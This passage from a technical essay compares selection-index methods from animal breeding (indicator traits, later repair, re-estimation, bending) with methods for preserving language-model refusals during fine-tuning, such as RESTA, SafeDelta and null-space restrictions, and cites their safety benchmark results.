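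The nearest match in breeding is an indicator trait, which is easier to measure than the trait of interest and genetically correlated with it. Preventing change in the indicator protects the trait of interest only partially. Suppose the breeder knows all breeding values exactly, U and R have a genetic correlation of 0.6, and an indicator has a correlation of 0.8 with R and is related to U only through R. Restricting the indicator would reduce the rise in R from 0.60 to 0.25 genetic standard deviations. PACT also appears to protect only partially. Wang and colleagues report attack success rates of about 6% to 9% on StrongREJECT but 13.5% to 29.5% on HarmBench, with task accuracy close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

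### Repairing the model after training

RESTA lets fine-tuning run without restriction and then adds a safety vector to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{tuned}} + \alpha\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

The vector $\delta_{\text{safe}}$ is the difference between a safe model and an unsafe version of it, and $\alpha$ sets how much of it to add. Zhou and colleagues point out that the vector also contains changes that suppress general abilities, so their own method, LSSF, projects it first. According to Kim and colleagues, SafeDelta keeps selected parts of the change that fine-tuning made, then compensates for the remaining safety loss.

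For small changes, a repair can give the same result as a restriction. In the two-weight model, an unrestricted step of size 0.1 followed by a step of 0.05 against the safety gradient leaves the weights at the same point as the projected step.

A breeder can also repair an unwanted change later by selecting in the opposite direction, but this takes more time. A developer can add a safety vector in minutes and try several values of $\alpha$ without retraining the model. In the two-trait example, selection on U alone at an intensity of 1 raises U by 0.71 and R by 0.42. Selecting for lower R at an intensity of 0.6 then returns R to its starting value and lowers U by 0.25. The net gain in U is 0.45, the same as from the restricted index, but the breeder has used 60% more selection.

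Large changes are harder to repair, because a vector calculated from one set of weights may have a different effect on another. RESTA worked fairly well in Zhou and colleagues' test of Qwen2.5-7B on question classification, where refusals of AdvBench requests rose from 20% to 94% and accuracy fell from 68% to 63%. On Llama-3.1-8B it failed on both refusals and accuracy, as described earlier. Trying many values of $\alpha$ also makes it more likely that one will pass a particular safety test by luck.

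### Measuring the relationships again

Re-estimating the covariances helps when selection changes them. It also helps when they stay the same, because the errors in separate estimates partly cancel. In the earlier example, an error of 0.2 in the genetic covariance moved R by 0.14 per generation, or 1.4 over ten generations at a selection intensity of 1. If the breeder made a new, independent estimate each generation, with errors of typically the same size, some errors would raise R and others would lower it. The typical total change in R after ten generations would be about $0.14\sqrt{10}$, or 0.44.

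The fine-tuning methods SafeGrad and OGPSA already recalculate their directions during training, while Kim and colleagues' WSR-Tune builds its coordinates once and keeps them fixed. Recalculating from a new batch of prompts averages out the peculiarities of each batch, just as new records average out errors for the breeder. But if every batch comes from the same 100 prompts, the errors are not fully independent.

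OGPSA is the only protective method that has been tested both with and without recalculating the safety subspace, using equal compute, on the models and tasks used here, and its results were mixed. The case for recalculating is therefore mostly mathematical.

### Shrinking unreliable estimates

When new data are expensive, breeders can make better use of a poor estimate through bending, a method Hayes and Hill proposed in 1981. It uses the roots (eigenvalues) of $P^{-1}G$, which are the heritabilities of certain combinations of traits and so should lie between 0 and 1. Sampling error spreads out the estimated roots, making the largest too large and the smallest too small, sometimes negative. An index built on such estimates gives too much weight to combinations that only look highly heritable.

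Bending pulls the roots towards their average. Let $M_b$ hold the variances and covariances between families and $M_w$ those within families, as estimated from the records. Kumar, Burdon and Garrick (2000), in *Impact of errors of estimating multivariate genetic parameters on selection efficiency*, give the formula as

$$M_b^{*} = (1-\gamma)\,M_b + \gamma\,\tau\,M_w$$

where $\tau$ is the average root of $M_w^{-1}M_b$ and $\gamma$ is the bending factor. The breeder then calculates $G$ and $P$ from $M_b^{*}$ and $M_w$. With $\gamma = 0$ nothing changes. With $\gamma = 1$ every combination of traits has the same heritability, and an unrestricted index simply weights each measurement by its economic value.

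Hayes and Hill suggested two rules for choosing $\gamma$. The breeder can increase it until no root is negative, or set it from the sample size alone, bending more when the sample is smaller. Gunawan and James (1986), in *The use of 'bending' in multiple trait selection*, checked the roots for body weight and wool traits in sheep and bent the estimates wherever they were inconsistent.

Kumar and colleagues compared bending with other methods in simulations of half-sibling families with 15 members each. With 25 families, the unmodified index achieved 71% of the best possible gain, while ignoring the genetic estimates and using economic weights alone achieved 83%. With 200 families, the unmodified index achieved 95%. In one case with 50 families and three traits, the best bending factor gave 83.5% of the possible gain and the factor recommended for that sample size gave 78.2%. Their own method,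 which moves the index coefficients directly towards the economic weights, gave 85.6%. The best figure for each method is somewhat optimistic, because finding the best amount of shrinkage required the true covariances, which a real breeder doesn't have.

These simulations measured total merit without imposing restrictions, but bending can weaken a restriction. In the two-trait example with families of 15, if the estimates were exactly right, a bending factor of 0.3 would change the restricted index from U − 0.6R to U − 0.5R, and R would rise by 0.07 per unit of selection intensity. Full bending would give U − 0.26R and a rise of 0.25. Bending reduces random errors but adds a bias, so a breeder who cares most about holding R constant should use it cautiously. It may also be unnecessary with enough data. In the simulations in *Expectation and variance of the estimator of the maximized selection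 response* (Cerón-Rojas and Crossa, 2020), indices based on estimated and true genetic covariances did not differ significantly in their response.

Of the breeding remedies, bending has the weakest counterpart among the protective methods described here. GuardSpace adds a number to the diagonal of its covariance matrix, which resembles ridge regression, a way of shrinking estimates that is related to bending. However, the projector that provides the protection does not use this number.

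A closer counterpart would bend the activation covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues show how heavily the sampled prompts use each direction. If a method penalised changes in a layer's outputs and moved each eigenvalue a fraction $\gamma$ of the way to the average $\bar\lambda$, the penalty would become

$$(1-\gamma)\,\lVert\Delta W X\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\bar\lambda\,\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2$$

The new term penalises the size of the update, much like Lisa's. It would give some protection to directions that the sampled prompts don't use, which might help when there are few prompts. GuardSpace's protection weakened badly when its projector came from only 120 prompts, so that would be a good setting for a test.

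### The case for exact restrictions

With a restriction, the user doesn't have to say how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Gibson and Kennedy are right that such a rate exists anyway, but they assume that the user wants to maximise a single quantity such as profit. A breeder can work out what a kilogram of adult turkey costs in feed, but it is much harder to say how many extra mathematics problems a model should solve to make up for one more answer about building a weapon, especially since the people harmed are usually not the ones who benefit. The penalty weight $\lambda$ isn't a clear statement of that judgement either, because its effect depends on the model, the length of training and the scale of both losses.

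An exact restriction also specifies a result that others can check. With a null-space method, an auditor who has both models and the sampled prompts can confirm that the models give the same outputs on those prompts, without knowing anything about the training. A breeder can check the restricted index only against an estimate of $G$, and has to wait for the offspring to see whether R really stayed the same. A penalty doesn't specify a particular result unless the developer adds a limit, such as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ on the rise in safety loss. An auditor can check that limit whichever method the developer used to meet it.

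Developers can combine the approaches, as some dairy breeders do. Berry and colleagues report that the Netherlands and Spain, among others, use economic values for some traits, typically milk production, and desired gains for others. A developer could similarly weigh speed, style and accuracy against each other in the task loss, restrict changes in refusals, and add a safety step to correct any drift that the restriction doesn't prevent.
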